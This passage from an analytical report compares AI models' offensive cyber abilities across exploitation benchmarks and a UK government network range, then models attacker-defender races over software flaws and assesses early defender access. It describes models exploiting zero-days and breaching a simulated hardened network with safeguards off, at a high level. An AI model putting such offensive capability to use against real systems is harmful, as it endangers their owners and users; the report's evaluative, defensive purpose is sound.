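Mythos Preview's attempts cost four times as much as GPT-5.5's, but a lack of time probably doesn't explain the other models' weaker results, because they stalled at widely varying points instead of running into the 300-turn limit. The software around the model did make some difference. When Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's own programming tool, it exploited one flaw to run its own code, at a cost of $17.80. Mythos Preview exploited that flaw in all three of its attempts, at a median cost of $43.

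Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox on more flaws than any other publicly available model, but never escaped it. When the researchers' software sent reminders during the task, GPT-5.5's count at this stage rose from 13 flaws to 22, while Gemini's fell from 16 to 8. With reminders, about three times as many connection failures cut Gemini's attempts short. The order of the public models therefore depends on how the researchers set up the test, but Mythos Preview ranks first regardless.

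CAISI, the US government's testing body, has also published ExploitBench scores, which Mosk gives as 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's most capable public model. These scores make the lead look smaller than it was. They measure the share of steps completed, so a model that often completes about half the steps scores fairly well even if it never takes control of anything. For an attacker, the difference between 18 flaws and none matters much more than the gap between scores of 57 and 41.

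Second place is too close to call. Anthropic's own June table, as quoted by the security company FireCompass, has Opus 4.8 at 40% and GPT-5.5 at 34%, but CAISI ranks GPT-5.5 higher.

Anthropic collaborated on ExploitBench and ExploitGym because no existing public test of exploitation was hard enough for Mythos Preview. A company that helps with a test may also learn how to do well on it. I am less worried about this because people do not grade the attempts, and because OpenAI later used both tests to advertise its own model.

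### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

By June, skeptics were pointing out that GPT-5.5 equaled Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen tests, most of them about exploitation, into a single index and compares each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead.

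Much of the disagreement came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Some early results, including AISI's first ones, came from a version that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Glasswing members received a stronger one. The matching scores of 3 out of 10 on "The Last Ones" therefore do not show that OpenAI had caught up within weeks. The models also scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests, which hid the difference between them.

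The 7-month estimate is rough. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. Because the intervals overlap, the difference of four or five months between the two models is a best guess and could be much smaller. But some jump in exploitation ability seems well established, because it appears in AISI's cyber ranges, in academic tests and in Anthropic's own work on real software.

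The best models had nearly maxed out every test that Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code, so it looked instead at flaws rated high or critical that 21 large organizations had disclosed. The number of these flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could mean Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, but Glasswing's free credits also made a much larger search possible. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search.

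There is some evidence that older tools were already good at finding software flaws. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, though, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. Stronger evidence comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on the code before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and made four false reports. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

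curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. One program can't settle the question either way. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery was probably that it made fewer false reports and judged better which flaws were serious. Both follow from its skill at exploitation, since a model that can build an exploit can prove that a flaw is real. They save a good deal of human time, but they don't establish that the model finds more flaws for the same money.

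### OpenAI catches up and overtakes

Anthropic's Mythos 5, released on June 9, scored 78% on ExploitBench in the company's June table. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of that model's successor. The two companies were also level on ExploitGym, with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model. The scores come from different companies' test runs, so a gap of a tenth of a point is too small to interpret, but they suggest that by late summer neither company had a meaningful lead in turning known flaws into exploits.

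GPT-6 Astra then scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. According to Epoch AI, ExploitGym's makers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code at all under the usual settings. If that estimate is right, Astra exploited roughly two thirds of the exploitable flaws.

Astra probably leads Anthropic's best model by about 20 points on ExploitBench. OpenAI compares Astra's perfect score with 70% for Claude Opus 5, a gap of 30 points, but Opus 5 was not Anthropic's strongest model for this work. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the company's cybersecurity tests, including ExploitBench, and at least equals Mythos 5. Anthropic's best model therefore probably scored 78% or higher.

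Memorization may also have contributed to Astra's perfect score. The 41 flaws were public, some of them since 2024, so the model's training data could have included descriptions of them. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Astra's drop from 100% to 39% suggests that it had memorized many of the old answers, but a difference between the two sets could explain some or all of the drop. Researchers knew or strongly suspected that the original flaws would let an attacker run code, which may not be true of all 20 new ones.

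Neither explains why Astra did seven times as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the new set. Memorization could explain the gap only if Astra had seen these recent flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol had not. Astra also found two zero-days during the test, which it can't have memorized, and used them in an exploit.

### Does Astra deserve a "Critical" rating?

On August 7, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1. A model qualifies if it can either exploit zero-days in many hardened systems without help or invent and carry out an attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

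OpenAI's evidence mostly concerned zero-day exploits. OpenAI reported that, in tests led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These results are serious, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and OpenAI had to decide for itself how many were enough.

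Irregular, the outside evaluator, tested Astra on more targets. In its FrontierCyber suite, a model must achieve a concrete goal, such as running code on a server, against current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
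| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular rated the challenges' difficulty in advance, but both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the ratings are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. The Elite results deserve more weight, because both models failed every Elite challenge.

Astra's successes included a zero-day in the latest release of a widely used open-source database. An attacker with network access to the server could use the flaw to run commands on it. Astra also broke into the part of a common browser that runs web page code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it. On an up-to-date mobile device, Astra found how an app with read-only access to text messages could change or delete them.

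Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but was not capable of "successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have guided the model more closely or chosen targets that suited it. On the evidence available in September, the rating was defensible but not clearly correct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) qualifies the rating, stating that Astra has these abilities "with the right tools and access".

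Irregular also provides one of the few direct comparisons between companies, CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry an attack through many stages and change its plan when something fails. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores different developers publish are comparable. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts, Mythos 5 in 36.7%, Mythos Preview in 29.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%, although Sol had equaled Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero.

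### The Zero Energy test

In December AISI published stronger evidence about attacks on whole networks. Its Zero Energy range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps. The network has separate Windows account systems for corporate, management and research use. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines run security software and sign or encrypt their internal traffic.

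The model starts on a computer with common attack tools and a connection to the network, but without a login. It must obtain the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it in place of the password. AISI told the models only the goal.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the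 range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

The models had to do original research to succeed. They guessed how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those guesses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. It said the behavior supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report on the test. I think AISI is right, because inventing an attack on a hardened network when given only the goal is very close to OpenAI's second definition of Critical, for which OpenAI's own evidence had been thin.

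It is less clear how much this proves about real networks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching. The setup error was a misconfigured router, which let the models skip the first stage of the attack by disguising their connections as coming from inside the network. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. The goal was to steal a login secret, so turning the feature off may have made the task easier. The systems also lacked any patches from September 2026 onward.

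Other differences from real networks could have helped or hindered the models. The test network was small and had no cloud services, which most companies now rely on. But it also had no real users to make mistakes and none of the forgotten old machines that attackers look for. The UK's NCSC thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could take over some share of British company networks without help, and it told organizations to revisit their risk assessments. AISI expects that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide would improve the results.

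Zero Energy shows a very large gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, but all three come from OpenAI, so it doesn't show how far behind Anthropic or Google is. Since both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, it can rank them only by speed and cost.

### How long the leads lasted

The table uses the dates when the companies announced or released their models. The date for GPT-5.6 Sol is the latest possible one, because OpenAI already listed it among its previous models on August 7.

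| Test | Leader | Overtaken by | Length of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, 57.2% (April 7), then Mythos 5, 78% (June 9) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5% (by August 7) | Four months at most |
| CyScenarioBench | Mythos Preview, 29.2% (April 7), then Mythos 5, 36.7% (June 9) | GPT-6 Astra, 59% (September 3) | Five months |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra, 42.4% (September 3) | Not overtaken by Fable 5.1, at 30.4% | Three months by early December, unless a newer model has closed the gap |

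Epoch AI's index uses a different method and gives a similar result. It put Mythos Preview four or five months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. The index includes ExploitBench and CyScenarioBench, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February, a model with that lead can handle tasks about twice as long as its rival can.

OpenAI's present lead is harder to measure because the scores above do not include Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, or Google's latest models. The Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro results show that Google was behind in the spring, but it has had more than half a year since then, longer than OpenAI needed to catch up with Anthropic.

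Release dates are also an imperfect guide to who had an ability first. By Mosk's account, Glasswing's launch partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and OpenAI knew roughly how good Astra was four weeks before releasing it. Counting from when each company first had its model would move both dates back about a month and leave Anthropic's lead about the same length. But the public can't see what either company is testing now, and this can matter quickly. AISI's two sets of results show that Mythos Preview improved substantially without a change of name.

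### Rankings that the tests can't provide

Most of these scores are for models running without their usual safeguards, and ordinary customers cannot buy those versions. According to OpenAI, the public version of Astra at launch would review code and write patches but would not create even a proof of concept for a flaw. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model. A company choosing a product for its security team could therefore find the highest-scoring model less useful than a lower-scoring one that does not block the work.

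The tests also provide little evidence about which company's model is best at avoiding detection. AISI's first ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had nobody to respond to them. Irregular tested evasion directly in a set of smaller exercises, where Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although Astra was far ahead of its predecessor on most of the other tests. A model that is better at breaking into networks but no better at avoiding detection is still at risk of being caught when defenders are watching, as they usually are on the well-defended networks that matter most to governments.

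AISI also did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker. Ranking models by that measure might produce yet another order, because a skilled criminal may need help with only one difficult step, and a model that fails to complete an attack alone could still provide that help.

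## Why does it matter who finds a flaw first?

If the company that makes the hospital's software finds the missing check first, it can send out a patch before anyone steals a password, but a criminal who finds it first may take the passwords before the company knows it has a problem. A simple model shows how much each side's speed affects the outcome, and when better AI changes the outcome.

### A model of the race

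Suppose that defenders find a given flaw at a rate of d a year and attackers find it at a rate of a. The two sides search independently and their rates stay constant. A rate of 0.1 means about a 10% chance of finding the flaw within a year, and a rate of 1 means about a 63% chance, because the chance of still not having found it after t years is e^(−rate × t), where e is about 2.718. The chance that attackers find the flaw first is their share of the combined rate:

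a / (a + d)

Finding the flaw first does not protect the hospital until it installs the fix. Let T be the number of years between the defenders' discovery and the installation. Attackers miss their chance only if defenders find the flaw first, which has probability d/(a + d), and attackers then fail to find it for another T years, which has probability e^(−aT). The chance that attackers have the flaw before the fix closes it is therefore:

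1 − [d / (a + d)] × e^(−aT)

The rates in the table are illustrative. Nobody has measured them.

| Who has strong AI | a | d | Fix installed at once (T = 0) | Fix takes three months (T = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 51% |
| Defenders only | 0.1 | 1 | 9% | 11% |
| Both sides | 1 | 1 | 50% | 61% |

Giving strong AI only to defenders cuts the attackers' chance from about 50% to 10%. When attackers get it too, their chance returns to 50% if hospitals install fixes immediately, but rises to 61% if they take three months. The 61% is worse than before either side had AI, because attackers who search ten times as fast get more searching done during the same delay.

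These percentages measure opportunities for attack, most of which don't lead to one. In Mosk's data, only about 1% of published flaws had a known attack within two months. An attacker who knows of a flaw still needs an exploit and a reason to use it, and may have to get past other protections. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists those other protections and the time an attack takes among the defenders' advantages. The attackers' advantages it lists include the freedom to choose whom to attack and when.

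The model also leaves out the fact that a patch shows attackers where to look. Suppose their rate jumps to 4 a year during the three months when the hospital has not yet installed the fix. The 11% in the table then becomes 67%, even though defenders still usually find the flaw first. Counts by the security company VulnCheck suggest this period matters a great deal. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that about 23% of the flaws with a confirmed attack in the first half of 2026 were under attack on or before the day of disclosure. The rest were first attacked later, and the median delay fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. Secret attacks are harder to count, so the true share of early ones is probably higher.

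### What a head start clears

A head start is the time between defenders gaining an ability and attackers gaining it. If it lasts L years, defenders find a share 1 − e^(−dL) of the existing flaws in that time, where d is the annual rate at which they find them. With d = 1, defenders find 39% of the flaws during a six-month head start. At the old rate of 0.1, they would have found 5%.

Suppose attackers search at a rate of 0.1 during those six months and at 1 afterward. If fixes are installed immediately, their chance of finding a given flaw before the fix is installed is 33%, compared with 50% if they had searched at 1 from the start. If installation takes three months, the chances are 42% and 61%. A temporary lead for defenders can have a lasting effect on old software, because fewer flaws remain by the time attackers catch up.

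But programmers keep writing new code with new mistakes. If a collection of programs has 1,000 flaws and programmers add 100 a year, defenders removing flaws at a rate of 0.1 would only keep the total the same. At a rate of 1, the total would fall to about 650 in six months and eventually settle near 100. The defenders' earlier head start doesn't help with flaws introduced after attackers have caught up.

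Software makers can gain a small head start on every release by running the model on new code before anyone outside can see it. According to WeLiveSecurity (2026), a security vendor's blog, any sensible development team can be expected to do this, and the practice will hopefully make new discoveries rare eventually. This advantage remains when attackers get the same model, unlike a lead over rival developers. It depends on the maker having access to a good model and on somebody fixing the flaws it finds before release.

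### How often do two people find the same flaw?

All of this assumes that fixing a flaw takes something away from attackers. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that it usually does. A flaw that nobody else would ever have found is harmless while it stays unknown, but publishing it exposes everyone who is slow to patch. By his reasoning, publication reduces the expected harm only if

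p × (S + P) > P

where p is the chance that attackers would otherwise find the flaw, S is the cost of their secret attacks, and P is the cost of the attacks that follow publication. If p is 10%, secret attacks must do nine times as much damage as public ones to justify publishing. If p is 63%, they need to do only about 0.6 times as much.

Rescorla then examined 1,391 flaws from 1997 to 2002 for signs that programs were running out of them. His most generous estimate was that half of a program's flaws disappear in about 2.5 years, and he could not rule out no decline at all. At the generous rate, a six-month head start would clear 13% of the flaws. But he limited his conclusion to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaws, and thought that automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

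Later evidence was a little more encouraging. In a doctoral dissertation, Ozment found that flaws were being discovered at a falling rate in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security. Mozilla is far more optimistic. Its *The zero-days are numbered* announced fixes for 271 Firefox flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. One search, however productive, cannot prove this, because it does not show how many flaws remain.

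Results from Linux suggest that many flaws may remain undiscovered. Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students at Arizona State University used older GPT models to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found about 300 flaws. A newspaper had reported that Mythos found 479. WeLiveSecurity reports that three GPT models found about 600 after the team organized the search better, and about 1,000 after further training on the properties of known flaws. The number found still depended heavily on how people searched, so they were evidently not close to finding them all.

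Counting how often people independently find the same flaw tests Rescorla's argument more directly. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of these, 12.7% were reported by at least two parties. The figure was 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. In both, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the original report.

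These figures are probably too low. Few people report a flaw after a patch is out, criminals do not report theirs, and some projects do not record duplicate reports. For example, OpenSSL's records list only one finder for Heartbleed, a flaw that two groups discovered within days of each other.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND studied flaws like those a government might keep for its own use. These flaws went an average of 6.9 years from private discovery to publication, according to the security company Flashpoint. Others rediscovered only 5.8% of them within a year and fewer than 1% within 90 days, according to Herr and colleagues. Much of the difference between these rates and those for ordinary bug reports comes from the choice of flaws. A government would pick flaws that are useful in operations, while ordinary bug reports cover many kinds. RAND's sample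 was also much smaller, with reliable dates for only about 127 flaws.

RAND's figure converts to a rate of about 0.06 a year in the model, and Herr and colleagues' figures convert to about 0.1 to 0.25. An attackers' rate of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable guess for the years before capable AI, though these studies counted rediscovery by anyone, not only by criminals.

The cluster of repeat discoveries in the first month contradicts the assumption that each flaw is found at the same constant rate. Some flaws are easier to find than others, or many people start looking in the same place at once. If the easy flaws are the ones attackers would find soonest, 39% understates the value of a head start, because defenders remove those flaws first.

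### Do similar models find the same flaws?

The rediscovery studies predate capable AI. If thousands of people now use a few similar models, they may find the same flaws much more often. The Linux kernel documentation tells anyone who finds a flaw with AI to treat it as already public, because such flaws regularly "surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" in May. He blamed people running the same tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. These accounts are good evidence that duplicates are common in one very popular target, but they don't show what share of all AI-found flaws are duplicates.

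*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 published flaws that an AI system had already found in eight open-source projects. Each model received the files to examine, without descriptions of the flaws, and had four tries. The best model found 65 flaws. All ten models found the same 21, and all ten missed the same 11. If the models' successes had been unrelated, we would expect fewer than one flaw in either group, so different models tend to notice and miss the same flaws.

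The overlap between models was far from complete. One attempt from each of the four best models together found an average of 68 flaws, slightly more than four attempts by the single best model. A model that found a given flaw usually missed it in at least one of its four attempts. An attacker who runs several cheap models might therefore find a flaw that defenders missed, even without having a better model.

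Most of the paper's authors work for AISLE, which found the original flaws and sells this kind of scanning, so it benefits if cheap models do well. The models were also told which files to read, which removed much of the difficulty. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 that every model missed were in infrastructure code written in C. The overlap may therefore be smaller for the software that governments worry about most.

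A smaller experiment suggests the same thing. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, chose six flaws in operating systems and video software that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos Preview or that matched its public statements. They gave three other models the right files and three attempts at each flaw. Only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded, five of them by GPT-5.5, and in four of the six tasks no model found the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 found the easiest flaw every time. That flaw resembled the one in the hospital example, as the program copied a message into a fixed space without checking the length that the sender had supplied.

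Rivals might still be able to find the other flaws despite the low score. Each stage of an attempt had a limit of 15 minutes, and the Claude model that the paper calls Opus 4.7 has the identifier of an older model from May 2025. But both experiments suggest that similar models will quickly rediscover the obvious flaws and find the subtle ones much less reliably, so a leader's advantage is more likely to last with subtle flaws.

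More frequent rediscovery strengthens the case for fixing flaws quickly, because it raises p in Rescorla's formula. It also makes secret flaws less valuable. IT Brief New Zealand, a trade publication, argues that secret flaws will stay useful for less time if several groups can search large programs at machine speed.

### When both sides search harder

Because attackers need only one flaw that works, defenders have to worry about all of them. More searching by both sides can still favor defenders, according to *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019). In its model of unknown software flaws, growing investment by both sides favors attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

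In a simplified case, a program has ten flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. Defenders fix whatever they find before attackers can use it, so attackers succeed if they find a flaw that defenders missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers succeed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At first, more searching helps attackers because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that attackers can use any flaw defenders have not found and fixed. Once defenders have found and fixed almost all the flaws, attackers mostly find ones that have already been fixed.

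AI helps both attackers and defenders search more thoroughly, so the result offers some hope in the long run. But defenders have to search nearly all of their software that thoroughly (90% is not enough in this example) and install fixes promptly. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who co-wrote *Taking Stock*, agreed in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favors defenders, provided they can get patches to users quickly. AI could therefore favor defenders in a browser that updates itself, but attackers in hospital equipment that nobody has updated for years.

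### What depends on which developer leads

A lead in finding flaws affects whose software gets fixed first, which government learns of the flaws first, who holds unfixed flaws, and who sets the terms of access. For most of these, a US lead over China matters more than whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead, which makes little difference.

The leading developer chooses who can search for flaws with its model first. According to Mosk, all twelve launch partners of Anthropic's Project Glasswing are headquartered in the United States. Their patches also protect foreign customers, such as a French hospital that runs Windows. If OpenAI led instead of Anthropic, the list of early users would change somewhat, but the largest security companies take part in both developers' programs. Huawei and Lenovo could not join Glasswing and had to rely on weaker Chinese models. If a Chinese developer took the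 lead, their products might be among the first to improve, and American companies might have to wait.

Governments may also learn about flaws at different times. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. It also forbids sharing the details with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. If Chinese software makers had a better Chinese model, the ministry would therefore learn about more flaws that foreign users of the same products did not know about. Anthropic and OpenAI both deal with the US government, so if one overtook the other, the same government would probably still hear first. Both companies have discussed their models' abilities with officials, but that is different from handing over a list of unfixed flaws.

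AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, so lists of unrepaired flaws build up. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and most were still undisclosed when Anthropic reported the total. Anyone who holds such a list can use it for defense or attack. In *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia model this as a choice between sharing a flaw to protect one's own country and keeping it secret to exploit others. The US government makes this choice through an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which it must weigh, among other factors, the chance that someone else will find the same flaw.

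Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years* reported that the long lifetimes RAND found made stockpiling these flaws look reasonable for both attackers and defenders. If others rediscovered flaws at a rate of 0.06 a year, they would take nearly 12 years to find half of a secret stock, compared with about eight months at a rate of 1 a year. Thieves can also take the stock. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released NSA hacking tools, and one of the flaws exposed by the release made the WannaCry worm possible. A large backlog of unfixed flaws therefore endangers the country that holds it, even if that country never intends to use them.

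Whether Anthropic or OpenAI leads matters most for the terms of access. In April, independent researchers could not use Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI let some vetted researchers use GPT-5.4-Cyber. But both companies restrict their strongest models and answer to the US government. A leading Chinese developer could set different terms, or give up all control over access by releasing its model's weights. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight Chinese model, ranked second of the ten models in HoF-Bench.

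### Are the leads too short to matter?

Leads between Anthropic and OpenAI have lasted four or five months. According to Mosk, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models performed about as well on hacking tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. At the illustrative rate of d = 1, defenders could clear 28% of existing flaws in four months and 44% in seven if they started searching on the first day. A company that spent two of its four months getting approval and setting up the tools would clear only 15%.

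Slow installation reduces the benefit further. If fixes take a year to install and defenders have a six-month head start, none of the flaws they find in that time will be closed when attackers catch up. In that case, the chance that attackers find a given flaw in time to exploit it falls only from 82% to 71%. Defenders may not need the leader's model, since the Arizona State team found more Linux flaws with older models than the total credited to Mythos.

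This objection is convincing for the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither leads the other for long, their early users overlap, and defenders can often switch from one company to the other. Installing patches a month sooner could easily matter more to the hospital's security than which of the two companies is ahead.

The argument that a head start is temporary is less convincing for a lasting US lead over China. A country that stays six months ahead gets a new head start in finding flaws with each generation of models, including flaws in code written since the last one. Rules about who may use a model and who must report flaws can also outlast any single lead. But the lead helps defense only if the right organizations get the model and install the fixes. Both countries also want to use some of the flaws themselves.

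## Has early access for defenders made software safer?

The companies that got Mythos Preview early have since disclosed many more flaws than before, and attackers do not seem to have exploited the extra ones. It is harder to tell whether users are safer, because nobody has measured how many installed the fixes. The most careful evidence is a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, who treated Project Glasswing as a natural experiment.

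### How the study works

Mosk compared 13 firms that had access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. He counted the flaws in each firm's products that became public each month, from six months before the launch to six months after it. He then calculated how much more the count grew at the Glasswing firms than at the Chinese ones. Anything that raises both groups' counts in the same proportion drops out of this comparison. His equation is:

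log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

N is the number of flaws published that month, and access is 1 once a firm has the model and 0 otherwise. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft publishing more flaws than a small router maker, and the month effect accounts for changes common to all firms. The logarithm makes this a comparison of percentage growth. Mosk estimates β at 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.19, so disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The average Glasswing firm published 29 flaws a month before the launch, so the estimate implies about 36 more a month for such a firm.

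The raw increase was much larger, from 29 a month to 116. Google and Microsoft account for about 70% of that increase, while the equation weights every firm's percentage growth equally.

A disclosure count is an indirect measure of security. It rises when a firm finds more flaws, when outsiders report more, or when the firm starts publishing flaws it used to fix quietly. It leaves out flaws that are still secret and some that have been publicly acknowledged. For example, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries without naming the libraries or giving CVE numbers, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026).

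The Glasswing firms could also have been publishing a backlog of old reports. Mosk tested this by measuring the time between a firm reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw. The median fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than three months did not change. These results make a backlog unlikely, but they do not prove that the firms had just found the flaws, because a firm might not reserve a number until its fix is ready.

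### Would these firms have pulled ahead anyway?

Anthropic chose some of the largest software makers in the United States, not a random sample, so these firms might have diverged from their Chinese counterparts in 2026 even without Mythos Preview. About two thirds of the Chinese group's flaws came from five firms, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. The table shows Mosk's main checks converted to percentages.

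| Comparison | Estimated rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms he identified by name | 90% |
| All Chinese firms, allowing for a steady upward trend at the Glasswing firms | 100% |
| All Chinese firms, allowing for access to Claude Opus 4.6 from February | 60% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, April and May only | 40% |
| A pretend launch one year earlier | None |

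The last row is reassuring, and the two groups did not diverge in the months before the launch partners got the model. Mosk also found no sign that China had tightened its disclosure rules, a change that would have made the Glasswing firms look better by comparison. Adding Russian firms did not change the result, but they contributed only ten flaws, too few to draw any conclusions about Russia.

The Opus 4.6 result is a stronger reason not to credit Mythos Preview with the whole 120%. Any American company could buy Opus 4.6, but Chinese firms could not use it, and allowing for this roughly halves the estimate. This adjustment probably gives Opus 4.6 too much credit, since it came out only two months before the launch and the Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview by the second month. From June, the Glasswing firms could also use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The 120% is therefore best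 read as the effect of having the best American models instead of Chinese ones.

The comparison with large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, avoids this problem because they could all buy the same public models. Its 40% estimate is barely distinguishable from zero on Mosk's usual statistical test. But it covers only the first two months, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also small. Some of the 26 firms may also have had Mythos Preview, since Anthropic gave it to more than 40 unnamed organizations. In May, Anthropic cited Oracle as a company that was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before, and if Oracle had the model, the 40% estimate is too low.

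The records of who found each flaw raise a further doubt. The Glasswing firms' own security teams went from about 4 credited finds a month per firm to 32, which is the most direct sign that the model helped. But credited reports from outsiders rose more in absolute terms, from about 18 a month to 54. Mosk assumes that outside researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. Some of these reports may have come from other Glasswing members, but part of the rise probably came from people using ordinary models to search popular American software.

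Early access very likely increased disclosures by a substantial amount. The true effect of Mythos Preview alone is probably well below 120%.

### Did the extra flaws matter?

Trivial findings from models do not seem to have inflated the count. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%, or 23 more a month per firm, though Mosk's definition of high impact is broad, covering every flaw whose potential damage is above the median. Flaws that an attacker can exploit remotely without a password about doubled. So did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a program showing a nurse a record meant only for a doctor. Models therefore helped with more than the memory errors they are known to find easily.

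Attackers seem to have had little interest in the additional flaws. Before the launch, they exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the lower share does not mean that attacks fell by two thirds.

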